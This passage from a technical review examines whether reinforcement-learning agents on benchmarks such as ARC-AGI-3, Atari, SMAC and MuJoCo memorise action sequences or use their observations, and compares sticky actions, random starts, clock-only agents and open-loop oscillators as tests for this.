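Newer benchmarks for language-model agents can have the same weakness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games with no instructions, so the player must work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it has released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games "using human replay". It wrote the program to show that scores on the public games prove nothing, and its official leaderboard doesn't report those scores. Official tests use 110 private games.

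Search did well on the six ARC-AGI-3 preview games of 2025. ARC Prize acknowledges in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that some of them "could be brute-forced without reasoning". In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe a leading entry that involves no training. It gives each screen an identifying code, records where each action leads, and heads for the nearest screen with an untried action, giving priority to clicks on objects that look like buttons. In full-length runs it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels.

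Unlike the Brute, this program merges histories that lead to the same screen, so it depends on what it sees and explores a graph of screens instead of an ever-branching tree. It still needs determinism because it tries each action only once per screen, and Rudakov and colleagues say it would fail in a game with randomness or hidden information. It also stalled on later levels with too many possible screens to cover.

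The designers responded by scoring efficiency. An agent's score on a level is the ratio of the human action count to its own, squared, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human baseline gets 1%. In the preview, Rudakov's entry completed 12 private levels with 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, while an entry built around a language model completed 5 with 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. For the full benchmark, the foundation also specified that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though it tolerates some lucky wins on opening levels.

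Efficiency scoring does not prevent replay, since a recording of a good human run is as efficient as the run itself. Only hidden games prevent it, and the high scores of 2026 come largely from hidden games. Frontier models scored below 1% in March, but GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on one of the private sets by September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The three winners of ARC Prize's mid-year competition prizes were all language-model agents, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

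*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition leaderboard. The agent takes a short batch of actions to test a guess about the rules, looks at the result, and records what it has confirmed or ruled out. Each batch is an open-loop sequence, but the agent uses the result of one batch to choose the next.

### What a memoriser's score says about other agents

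On a deterministic emulator, no score can prove that an agent uses its observations. The Brute can score 6,909 on Asterix without reacting to the game, so DQN's 3,501 can't show that DQN reacts to it. DQN scored four times as much as the Brute on Beam Rider, but that doesn't show it either, because anyone could record the button presses from one of DQN's games, replay them on the same emulator, and get the same score.

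The Brute and JERK memorise action sequences, but it doesn't follow that DQN does. Both are programmed to record the exact actions they take. DQN has only the weights of one network, which it adjusts using single steps drawn in random order from many past games. In these experiments its input was the last four frames, with no step counter and no memory of earlier play. Such a network can't replay a timed sequence blindly, unless the sequence is as simple as always pressing Up, because its only cue to the time is the screen. If DQN memorised Asterix, it must have done so by learning which action to take for each screen. An agent with a recurrent network, like the one that learned Bowling, can count steps internally without using the screen.

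## Random starts and sticky actions as tests for memorisation

A recorded sequence of button presses earns its score only if the game repeats itself exactly. Researchers can therefore test for memorisation by disturbing the game slightly and measuring how much of the score remains. Some vary the starting state, and others interfere with the agent's actions during play. These methods leave different parts of the game deterministic, so they detect different kinds of memorisation.

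### Varying the start

The most common method is the no-op start. DQN's episodes each began with a random number of "do nothing" actions, drawn uniformly from 0 to 30. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, notes that 30 has remained the maximum in most implementations. At 60 frames per second, 30 no-ops last half a second.

After that half second the game is as deterministic as before, so a range of 0 to 30 no-ops produces at most 31 different games. An agent needs just under 5 bits of information to identify which game it is in, and can then replay a sequence stored for that game. Machado and colleagues therefore warn that methods like the Brute still perform well from random starts. A no-op start mainly rules out blind replay of a single sequence.

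The effect of initial no-ops varies by game. Machado and colleagues say that no-ops have no effect in Freeway. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists eight games, including Bowling and Breakout, in which the screen stays frozen until the player presses a button, so a short wait might not disrupt a replayed sequence there either. However, Hausknecht and Stone, who used up to 499 no-ops, found that the wait changed a memorising agent's score in all 61 games except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim about Freeway. Perhaps waiting eight seconds has an effect that waiting half a second does not, or perhaps a hidden counter keeps running while nothing visible happens.

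With human starts, the agent begins partway through a game played by a person. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, used them to further test the robustness of Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces its overestimation of action values. The agent meets far more varied situations than it does after a few no-ops. But the game is still deterministic after the start, and someone has to choose the starting states. Scores from different states also aren't comparable. As Machado and colleagues point out, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong but not from a position late in the game.

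### Interfering with the actions

Noise in the actions lasts for the whole episode, so an agent can't escape it by recognising where it started. The simplest version has a small chance at each frame of replacing the agent's action with a random one. This can be unfair to a good player. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one wrong hop can send the player off the edge.

Random actions also raise awkward design questions, which Hausknecht and Stone set out. The environment could overwrite the agent's action or insert an extra one after it, and it could either report the change to the agent or not. Reporting the change complicates the interface, but leaving it unreported hides information the agent may need to learn from the step. They thought the least bad option was for researchers to agree on a standard rate, add the random actions to their own agents, and report doing so.

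Random frame skips vary how long each action lasts. In older versions of the Atari environments, each action ran for two, three or four frames, chosen at random. The agent's chosen action always takes effect immediately, which Machado and colleagues consider a flaw because it gives the agent perfect reaction time. The agent also can't respond to anything that happens while an action is running.

Machado and colleagues preferred *sticky actions*. At each frame, the environment may ignore the agent's new choice and repeat the action it executed on the previous frame. If a is the agent's choice, Aₜ is the action executed at frame t, and ς is the stickiness, then

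Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, and Aₜ = Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς.

The recommended stickiness is 0.25. According to the Farama Foundation, this was the highest value at which human testers couldn't detect any delay.

Suppose the agent switches to a new action and keeps asking for it. The old action then runs for k extra frames with probability ςᵏ(1 − ς), which at 0.25 is 0.25ᵏ × 0.75. The new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in about 19%, and two frames late in about 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame. (The 2017 paper prints the formula with its two factors swapped, as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which would make the average delay three frames.)

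These delays are tiny, but they add up for an agent that depends on exact timing. A sequence with 20 changes of action keeps its exact timing with probability 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. The delays in those 20 changes contain about 22 bits of randomness, roughly as much as a choice among three million equally likely levels, and none of this randomness is visible on the first screen.

Most Atari agents choose an action only once every four frames. The sticky-action rule still applies at every frame until the new action takes effect, so the old action repeats for the whole four-frame step in only one of every 256 changes. The agent can also choose a different action while the old one is repeating and have it take effect early, which distinguishes sticky actions from a random delay. For example, a Q\*bert player heading for the edge can switch to "do nothing" before landing, and the old command will probably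 not last long enough to carry it over. Under a random delay, the old command would run until the delay ended.

Sticky actions don't randomise everything in an environment. *STORI* (2025), a taxonomy of random environments, classes sticky actions as noise that affects only what the agent's actions can influence. If enemies appear on a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on the player, an agent can still memorise it. Sticky actions don't vary the starting state either, and Castro thinks they work best in combination with no-op starts.

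Sticky actions also do not affect the policy of always pressing Up in Freeway, which earns about 65% of the best possible score, according to Norton (2026), *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### A memoriser and its noise-trained twin

Hausknecht and Stone wanted a type of noise that would lower a memorising agent's score but not a robust agent's. They reused two agents from earlier work, produced by NEAT, a method that evolves neural networks by keeping and varying the ones that score well. *Memorizing-NEAT* had evolved on the deterministic emulator, and *Randomized-NEAT* on the same games with a random action on 0.5% of frames. Randomized-NEAT scored lower than Memorizing-NEAT without noise but tolerated noise better.

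Random actions on just 0.5% of frames, or about one every three seconds, were enough to stop memorizing-NEAT from playing well, so the agent evidently had trouble recovering from even a few unplanned moves. Repeated actions hurt it just as much but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, which lost more from random actions. The long no-op starts hurt randomized-NEAT badly, and Hausknecht and Stone thought they might be too harsh a test. They concluded that repeating actions was the best of the three methods.

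This comparison favours noise in the actions, because randomized-NEAT had evolved with that kind of noise. An agent that had evolved with random starts might have coped with no-ops and done badly with repeated actions. Each result also comes from a single evaluation of the 61 games, with scores rescaled separately in each comparison, so the figures are better evidence of an effect's direction than of its size.

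Calling the first agent a memoriser also goes slightly beyond the evidence. Its collapse proves that it was brittle, but a network that read every screen and had learned what to do only along one route might collapse in the same way.

### The Brute and DQN under sticky actions

Machado and colleagues repeated their comparison of the Brute, Sarsa(λ) and DQN with a stickiness of 0.25. Each cell gives the score without sticky actions, then the score with them.

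| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute kept about 4% of its score on Asterix, and DQN kept 89%. DQN's scores on the other four games barely changed, while Sarsa(λ) lost up to 19%. So on these five games, sticky actions distinguish an algorithm that depends on determinism from two that don't.

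The experiment doesn't establish whether DQN had memorised anything in the deterministic games, because all three algorithms trained afresh under the noise. DQN's score under noise shows that it can learn to play a noisy game. The experiment didn't test a DQN that had trained without noise and then played with it, and that agent might have learned something quite different.

The same caution applies to the Brute. Its score of 308 on Asterix shows how well its search does when it can hardly ever return to a promising position, not how well its best sequence from the deterministic game would do under noise. A less fragile way of replaying the same presses might score higher. The script that replayed button presses in Sonic the Hedgehog worked despite a milder form of delay.

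*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a software framework for this kind of research, lists the original DQN's published settings as 10% random actions in training and 1% in evaluation. This is indirect evidence that DQN was unlikely to be blindly replaying a precisely timed sequence, because it earned its published scores at twice the rate of random actions that derailed memorizing-NEAT. The evidence is weaker for Rainbow and other successors, which took only 0.1% random actions in evaluation. At four frames per action, they played for more than a minute on average between random actions.

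### Turning the noise on after training

Norton ran the missing test in Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, though with a different kind of agent. The agents learned with PPO, but their image-processing layers, which Norton calls *frozen*, kept their random initial weights, and only the later layers learned.

| Breakout agent | Score without noise | Score at stickiness 0.25 |
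|---|---|---|
| Frozen layers, trained without noise, first run | 221 | 130 |
| Frozen layers, trained without noise, second run | 351 | 26 |
| Frozen layers, trained without noise, third run | 303 | 26 |
| Frozen layers, noise introduced gradually, three runs | not reported | 49, 63 and 53 |
| All layers trained, noise throughout | 388 | 298 |

Two of the three agents trained without noise lost more than 90% of their scores, and the other lost 41%. That agent had trained for roughly half as long as the others, so longer training in a deterministic game might make an agent more brittle, but three runs are too few to tell.

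All three of these agents used their observations. When Norton disabled the few active neurons in the first trained layer, through which all information from the screen has to pass, their scores fell to about 2. Like DQN, these networks had no step counter. The agents were still brittle, perhaps because they had learned what to do only along familiar routes, or because they could track the ball perfectly well but had learned to rely on a paddle that always moves at once. The degree of brittleness doesn't show which explanation is right.

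With frozen layers, the agents trained with gradually introduced noise scored only about 55 under it, and training at a fixed stickiness of 0.25 failed. The first agent, which had never trained with sticky actions, beat all of them with 130. So part of the drop from 303 to 26 reflects how hard noisy Breakout is for a network that can't learn its own visual features. Norton's results show that a high-scoring agent can fail when its actions become slightly unreliable, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary DQN or PPO agents would fail this way.

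### What noise costs a skilled player

Machado and colleagues wanted noise that would leave the games' difficulty unchanged for algorithms that don't exploit determinism. Sticky actions only roughly meet that standard. Norton's best agent had all its layers trained under noise, yet it still scored 23% less with noise than without. Sticky actions can make a paddle move too late to hit the ball, even if the agent is tracking the ball well. A drop in score is therefore evidence of memorisation only if it is larger than the drop for a skilled agent, and measuring that requires a second agent for comparison.

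In Castro and colleagues' experiments, sticky actions typically lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, although Rainbow seemed to do better with them on Space Invaders. Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN either way, so the noise did little harm to the ranking. But in another of their comparisons, on Seaquest, the algorithm C51 led by a large margin under the published settings, while IQN led under the new defaults, which include sticky actions. Several other settings changed at the same time, so sticky actions may not be the reason.

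*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) measures scores on a scale from 0% for a random player to 100% for the human world record. Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20% in the original evaluation to 2.61% under Machado and colleagues' recommendations, a drop nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow. But besides adding sticky actions, the recommendations stop agents from treating the loss of a life as the end of a game and make them choose among all 18 joystick actions, so this comparison, too, doesn't show how much of the drop comes from stickiness.

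Noise can hurt learning as well as performance during play. Van Hasselt and colleagues call the deterministic Atari games, in some ways, a best case for DQN's kind of learning, because no randomness distorts its estimates. Norton suggests that sticky actions make the task more complex. In Pong, frozen agents trained without noise used one to three neurons in their first trained layer, while those trained with gradually introduced noise used five to eleven. But one agent trained at a constant stickiness of 0.25 also used only three, so how the noise is introduced may matter as much as the noise itself.

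Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that will be tested with noise may train without it. Go-Explore set its record on Montezuma's Revenge partly by exploring a deterministic emulator, and its creators argued for having some benchmarks that allow training without noise and some that don't. Toromanoff and colleagues require the same noise in training and testing, because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. Their rule is sensible for ranking algorithms, but it makes the test less useful for detecting memorisation, since an agent trained under the test noise could adapt to it.

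### Overfitted agents that pass

An agent can also memorise its training levels and still cope with noise. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) showed this with small mazes in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each maze contains two objects worth 1 point each, two worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the episode, so the maximum score is 2.1. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 levels and tested them on unseen levels.

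In the simplest mazes, the agents reached a score of 2.1 on their training levels regardless of how many there were. On new levels, the best three agents averaged −0.1 after training on 10 levels and 2.1 after training on 10,000, a difference that could not be seen in the training scores.

Zhang and colleagues then made memorisation the only way to succeed. In each training level, they flipped the sign of each object's reward at random, so a bomb might add a point in one level and subtract one in the next. Each level kept the same flips whenever it was repeated. With 1,000 such levels, the agents still earned 2.0 in training, but −0.1 on new levels.

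Adding random starting squares, sticky actions or both during training slightly improved performance on new levels, but in the simplest mazes the agents still learned the random levels almost perfectly. In larger mazes with obstacles, using both made it harder for the agents to memorise a large number of levels.

Noise was no better at detecting memorisation. Zhang and colleagues trained agents without noise, then tested them on their training levels with sticky actions, random starts or both. In the simplest mazes, agents that failed on new levels still scored highly in all of these tests.

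Individual runs suggest why. One agent had trained on only ten levels of a maze with tunnels. When a sticky action pushed it one square off its route, it stepped back, continued, and collected nearly the full reward. When it started from an unfamiliar square in the same maze, it spent all 200 steps stuck in a corner. Zhang and colleagues call what it had learned a "soft" lookup table. The table covered its usual route and the nearby squares, which it had often visited through random actions in training. Another agent, trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards, could navigate from any square and had learned which objects gave rewards in each level. It passed both tests, although what it had learned about rewards was no use in a new level. Zhang and colleagues picked these mazes by hand as illustrations, but the results match the average scores.

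In their main tests, Zhang and colleagues repeated the action that the agent had *proposed* a step earlier, not the one the environment had *executed*. An agent that keeps proposing a new action then gets it at most one step late. This is much milder than the rule in the Arcade Learning Environment, and agents still scored well at a stickiness of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the executed action, but this too failed to separate the agents that could handle new mazes from those that couldn't, at any level of stickiness. At very high levels every agent failed, because the environment did little but repeat the initial "stay".

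Errors are also easier to recover from in the mazes. A wasted step usually only delays the agent, which can walk back, whereas in Breakout the agent loses the ball if the paddle arrives late. This difference probably explains much of the contrast with Norton's agents, and it means that the same stickiness can be a severe test in one game and almost no test in another.

More importantly, Zhang and colleagues' agents used their observations to recognise the level and find their place in it, so a test for blind replay had little to detect. The experiment is a reason not to treat a good score under sticky actions as proof of general skill, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether sticky actions expose an agent that replays a long, precisely timed sequence without using its observations.

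Zhang and colleagues recommend testing on separate levels even when the environment is random. In their mazes, they also preferred random starts to sticky actions, because starting somewhere unfamiliar is a bigger change. Atari researchers have less choice, since it is hard to generate arbitrary valid states in an emulator. A game's alternative modes and difficulty settings, which the Arcade Learning Environment has supported since version 0.6.0, are the nearest equivalent to a separate test level. Freeway has eight modes and two difficulties, but Asterix has only one of each, so it has no other setting to reserve for testing.

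### What researchers use now

The Arcade Learning Environment now comes in two standard versions with different stickiness settings. v5 follows Machado and colleagues and sets stickiness to 0.25, while NoFrameskip-v4 sets it to zero. In its documentation, the Farama Foundation calls NoFrameskip-v4 the most popular environment and warns that stickiness can lower an agent's performance. Researchers should therefore check the setting before comparing training curves.

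Other toolkits also differ on whether sticky actions are on by default. Dopamine turns them on. EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of an environment in parallel, leaves them off so that results are deterministic. The Atari environment in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* also leaves them off.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use sticky actions, random no-ops, or both. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses stickiness of 0.25 and all 18 actions, as Machado and colleagues recommended. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the games are deterministic by default and relies on random no-ops, as DQN did a decade earlier. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines stickiness of 0.25 with up to 30 no-ops. Its agents hold each action for 16 frames instead of the usual four, so the average delay from stickiness, a third of a frame, is a much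 smaller fraction of each action.

Sticky actions are now also used to test models that never trained on the game. *VS-Bench* (2025) has vision-language models, which take images and text as input, play Pong with stickiness of 0.25 and between 1 and 30 opening no-ops. Many of the models fail to score a single point against the built-in opponent, so memorised timing is not the main concern there.

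Some papers do not make clear whether they used sticky actions. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents for 100,000 steps per game, and its description of the environment lists up to 30 no-ops but no stickiness value. If the value was zero, each game had at most 31 different openings and was deterministic after that.

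## Agents trained without observations

To test directly whether a task needs observations, researchers train one agent normally and another that receives only the number of the current time step. They then compare the agents' scores.

A clock-only agent can learn only an open-loop policy, in effect a schedule of actions. If it scores as well as the normal agent, then observations earned the normal agent no extra reward. Both agents learn by the same algorithm, so the comparison is fairer than one between DQN and a hand-written memoriser like the Brute. (Scripted action sequences serve as a similar reference for language agents.)

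Success is stronger evidence than failure in this design, because a clock-only agent that scores badly may have failed to find a good sequence of actions even though one exists, as the Brute did in Freeway.

### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of 14 small battles, or maps, in the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the other side. Each agent sees only the area around its own unit and can't send messages, so the benchmark looked like a good test of cooperation with limited information. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies the algorithm QMIX to SMAC, lists randomness among the benchmark's features because the enemy behaves differently from run to run.

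In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether that randomness makes observations necessary. Their normal agents received the usual observations plus the step number. Their clock-only agents received only the step number and their own identity number, so each unit could learn its own schedule of actions. They trained agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, and QMIX, which combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the whole team. They trained clock-only QMIX agents only on the maps that clock-only MAPPO agents had not completely solved.

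The clock-only MAPPO agents won as often as the normal ones on four maps, including 2s3z (two stalkers and three zealots per side) and 3s5z (three stalkers and five zealots per side). On 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines face nine, the clock-only agents won often, but much less often than the normal agents. Neither algorithm learned a good schedule for 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z or corridor, a map on which six zealots have to block a narrow passage against 24 zerglings.

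On 2c_vs_64zg, where two colossi face 64 zerglings, clock-only QMIX did well, whereas clock-only MAPPO learned nothing. A successful schedule therefore existed, and MAPPO failed to find it. Such schedules may also exist for the four maps where both algorithms failed, although failure by both is stronger evidence against this than failure by one.

Schedules work in SMAC largely because each map always has the same teams in the same places. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) also points out that SMAC's observations contain no noise and that its starting states vary little. The enemy's behaviour varies, but on many maps this evidently doesn't change the best orders much.

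The clock-only agents still received some information about the game. At each step, SMAC gave them a list of available actions, which included attacking an enemy only if that enemy was in range. An agent could therefore put nearly all its probability on attacking a certain enemy and the rest on moving forward. It would move forward while the enemy was out of range and almost always attack once the enemy was in range, so it would be reacting to the game rather than following a fixed sequence.

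A later experiment by Ellis and colleagues suggests that the list matters. They built a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it. Hiding enemies from the rest of the team made little difference to the results while agents still had the list, so the researchers removed the list from that variant.

The game engine also helps, because a unit ordered to attack an enemy beyond its actual striking range automatically walks up to the enemy. A schedule of attack orders can therefore tolerate small differences in position that would ruin a schedule of exact movements. So the result on 3s5z shows that a team can win without the usual observations, but it doesn't quite show that a team can win by replaying a recording.

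### Predicting a trained team's value estimates

In their second test, Ellis and colleagues used only teams that received observations. For each map, they took three trained QMIX teams and recorded 12,288 battles by each. QMIX learns to estimate the total reward the team will earn from the current step onwards, and the researchers trained a new network to reproduce these estimates from the recordings, with some or all of the features blanked out. When all the features were blank, the network could use only the number of steps that had passed.

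When Ellis and colleagues hid all the features, the network's typical error (the root-mean-square error) was below 10% of the average value on all but two of the maps they tested.

| Map | Clock-only agents | Error with everything hidden | Error with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27m_vs_30m | won often | 5.1% | 3.6% |
| 8m_vs_9m | won often | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | QMIX did well, MAPPO failed | 7.2% | 1.8% |
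| corridor | failed | 7.8% | 3.7% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | failed | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | failed | 12% | 5.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | failed | 21% | 14% |

Ellis and colleagues take the low errors as further evidence that SMAC doesn't require agents to respond to their observations. The table supports this only in part. Clock-only agents did fail on the maps with the largest errors, but none learned to win on corridor either, where the error is only 7.8%.

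A predictable value doesn't imply a predictable action. A team that reacts skilfully at every step may win nearly every battle in about the same time, so its expected remaining reward falls along much the same curve in each one. The recorded teams could see, and their reactions helped keep the battles similar. Small errors in predicted value can also hide important choices, because two actions may differ in value by only a few per cent even when one of them leads to defeat a little later.

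The extra error from hiding the features is also a poor guide to whether a schedule works. It was 5.4 percentage points on 2c_vs_64zg, where a schedule does work, and 4.2 on corridor, where nobody has found one. The clock-only agents are better evidence because they had to choose actions and win.

### What random teams and positions change

Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 so that a single schedule would not suit every battle. Before each battle, it draws each unit's type at random from three types belonging to one of StarCraft's three races. Two are ordinary types with a 45% chance each, and the third is a special type with a 10% chance. The special types are the colossus, which is very powerful; the medivac, which heals but can't attack; and the baneling, which blows itself up. In evenly matched battles, both sides get the same mixture.

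Starting positions vary too. In some battles, the agents' units start at random places on one side of the map, with the enemy in mirror image on the other. In others, the agents' units start in the centre with enemies around them on the diagonals. An agent can therefore no longer infer from its identity number what kind of unit it controls or where that unit starts. SMACv2 also replaces SMAC's uniform sight and attack ranges with ranges close to those in the real game.

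Clock-only agents learned no good policy on any SMACv2 map, even though they still had the list of allowed actions. All of them used MAPPO, which had also failed to find the schedule for the two colossi, so this doesn't prove that no useful schedule exists. But normal agents often won on some of the same maps, and one schedule seems unlikely to suit a medivac in one battle and a marine in the next.

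The value estimates also became harder to predict. On the three SMACv2 maps with five units a side, the errors were 18%, 24% and 33% with all features hidden, compared with 6%, 9% and 16% with all features visible. Hiding the features added between 12 and 18 points, compared with about 7 at most on the old maps.

When Ellis and colleagues removed the random starting positions from SMACv2, normal MAPPO agents won nearly 100% of battles, so the random positions account for much of the added difficulty. The researchers didn't repeat this test with agents that see only the timestep, so it isn't clear whether random positions or random teams do more to stop those agents from winning.

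SMACv2 varies the start of each battle, as no-op starts do in Atari, but with far more possible openings. Training an agent that sees only the first moment of each battle would show whether knowing the initial teams and positions is enough to play well. Ellis and colleagues didn't train one, so their results rule out blind replay more clearly than they rule out recognizing the opening and then replaying memorized actions.

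The original SMAC remains in use. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a standard testbed and reports experiments on both versions.

### Walking without feedback

One might expect robots to need their observations more than StarCraft units do, since a walking robot that can't feel itself tipping over ought to fall. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested this on five standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They replaced the usual neural network with one oscillator for each joint. The target position of joint i at time t is

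qᵢ(t) = aᵢ sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ,

where aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, bᵢ sets the midpoint of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed while the sine is positive, when the leg swings, and at another while it isn't, when the leg supports the body:

dθᵢ/dt = ω_swing if sin(θᵢ + φᵢ) > 0, and ω_stance otherwise.

All joints share the same two speeds. These equations don't depend on what the robot is doing, so a computer could calculate every target before the episode begins.

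The CMA-ES optimiser searches for good values of the dozen or so parameters, using only the total reward from each episode. Swimmer, a chain with two joints, needs only a simple controller. Raffin and colleagues' example program uses two sine waves at 0.62 cycles per second, the second shifted by 0.95 of a cycle.

They compared the oscillators with several reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is popular in robotics. Each method trained for one million steps, and the oscillators also had a longer run of three million.

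| Task | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,235 | 2,130 | 796 | 4,514 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 2,400 | 4,003 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1,241 | 2,056 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer (no legs) | 356 | 357 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 1,508 | 2,500 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

With equal training, the oscillators beat PPO on three tasks and lost on two, so Raffin and colleagues call the two comparable. SAC did far better on every task except Swimmer. PPO's scores on Hopper and Walker2d are identical, including the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.

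On four of the tasks, SAC's lead over the oscillators is large enough that feedback probably matters. The lead is only a rough measure of the value of feedback, because sine waves are a small family of possible schedules. When the search ran for longer, the oscillators' scores on those four tasks rose by about two-thirds, so better schedules existed than the ones found at first.

As in SMAC, the policy ignores its observations but something beneath it does not. A simple controller turns each target position into a turning force, or torque, on the joint:

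torque = P × (target position − actual position) − D × joint speed,

where P and D are fixed numbers. The controller therefore reads the joints' positions and speeds throughout. Raffin and colleagues count it as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with motors that accept target positions. Even so, the controller knows nothing about whether the body is leaning or how fast it is moving forward.

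### Noise, broken sensors and pushes

Raffin and colleagues then interfered with the trained policies in two ways. They first corrupted one sensor reading by adding random noise, fixing it at zero, or fixing it at a large constant value. SAC's performance fell quickly. PPO also got worse, though it was among the more robust algorithms. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't read the sensor. The researchers didn't corrupt the joint controller's own readings, so the test doesn't show how the oscillators would perform with faulty joint sensors.

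SAC did much better when it had trained with noise on the same sensor. Raffin and colleagues conclude that it became more robust by learning to ignore a reading it never needed, while SAC trained without the noise had come to depend on that reading.

The second kind of interference was a series of about 50 random pushes per episode. These did worsen the performance of the oscillators, which can't detect a push or recover from a fall.

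### The test on a real robot

Raffin and colleagues also tried SAC and the oscillators on a cat-sized, four-legged robot with eight joints and springs between its motors and limbs. They trained both in a simulator to move forward as fast as possible, without varying the simulator's physics or adjusting the reward to encourage a usable gait. Then they ran the trained controllers on the real robot for ten episodes.

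| Method | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC lost 95% of its speed, while the oscillators lost about a third. According to Raffin and colleagues, 0.36 m/s was the fastest walk yet recorded for this robot.

Machado and colleagues' contrast between brittle open-loop and robust closed-loop solutions would suggest the opposite result. But the two methods also differed in how smooth their commands were. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands, and the simulator didn't model the behaviour of the motors that had to carry them out, whereas the oscillators could produce only smooth movements. The comparison therefore shows that a policy without feedback can transfer well when one with feedback fails, but it doesn't show that feedback caused SAC's failure.

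### Why a fixed schedule can survive small disturbances

The proof that a fixed sequence can be optimal relies on a deterministic environment, but a schedule can succeed without one. The walking robot's schedule worked even though real floors, motors and starting positions are never exactly the same twice.

Whether an agent can succeed without observations depends on whether its errors shrink or grow. Suppose a robot starts slightly out of position, and each stride multiplies the error by 0.9. After 50 strides, only about 0.5% of the error remains, and the robot has returned to its normal gait without sensing anything. If each stride instead multiplies the error by 1.1, the error grows to 117 times its original size and the robot falls. In Atari games such as Breakout, errors often grow.

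Bodies with low, wide stances or springy legs may reduce errors by themselves. The controller in each joint also helps by pulling the joint back towards its target. Raffin and colleagues connect their results to research on robots' natural dynamics, but they didn't measure how quickly errors fade, so mechanical stability is a plausible but untested explanation. They had expected success on Swimmer but were surprised by success on Hopper and Walker2d, which have to balance.

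The simulated tasks provide weaker evidence than the robot does. Their standard versions add small random offsets to the joints' positions and speeds at the start of each episode, so a schedule can't depend on an exactly repeated start, but the simulated physics is deterministic after that. Raffin and colleagues didn't vary the size of the offsets, which would have shown how much error the gaits could tolerate.

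A gait that tolerates small errors can still fail after a large one, and the pushes lowered the oscillators' scores. Whether an open-loop policy is brittle depends on the body and the disturbance, so it has to be measured for each.

### Agents that can see but may not look

An agent that receives only the current timestep can succeed on 3s5z, but this doesn't show how a normal agent wins there. The normal agent may still have learned to use its observations.

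Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured how closely normal agents' actions follow their observations in SMAX, a separate implementation of the same kinds of battle. They divided the mutual information between each observation and the action taken by the total uncertainty about the action, so that 0 means the observation doesn't help predict the action and 1 means it determines the action completely. On SMAX's version of 3s5z, the result was between 0.64 and 0.71, depending on the algorithm and network. Normal agents' actions therefore depended strongly on their observations, even though clock-only agents can win on a very similar map.

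This does not prove that the agents were reacting to the enemy. If a battle unfolds in nearly the same way every time, the enemy's remaining health indicates roughly how many steps have passed. An agent could therefore be using its observations only to track time, or counting steps internally as the Bowling network did, and its actions would still correlate with what it saw. Tessera and colleagues warn that their measure captures statistical dependence, not cause.

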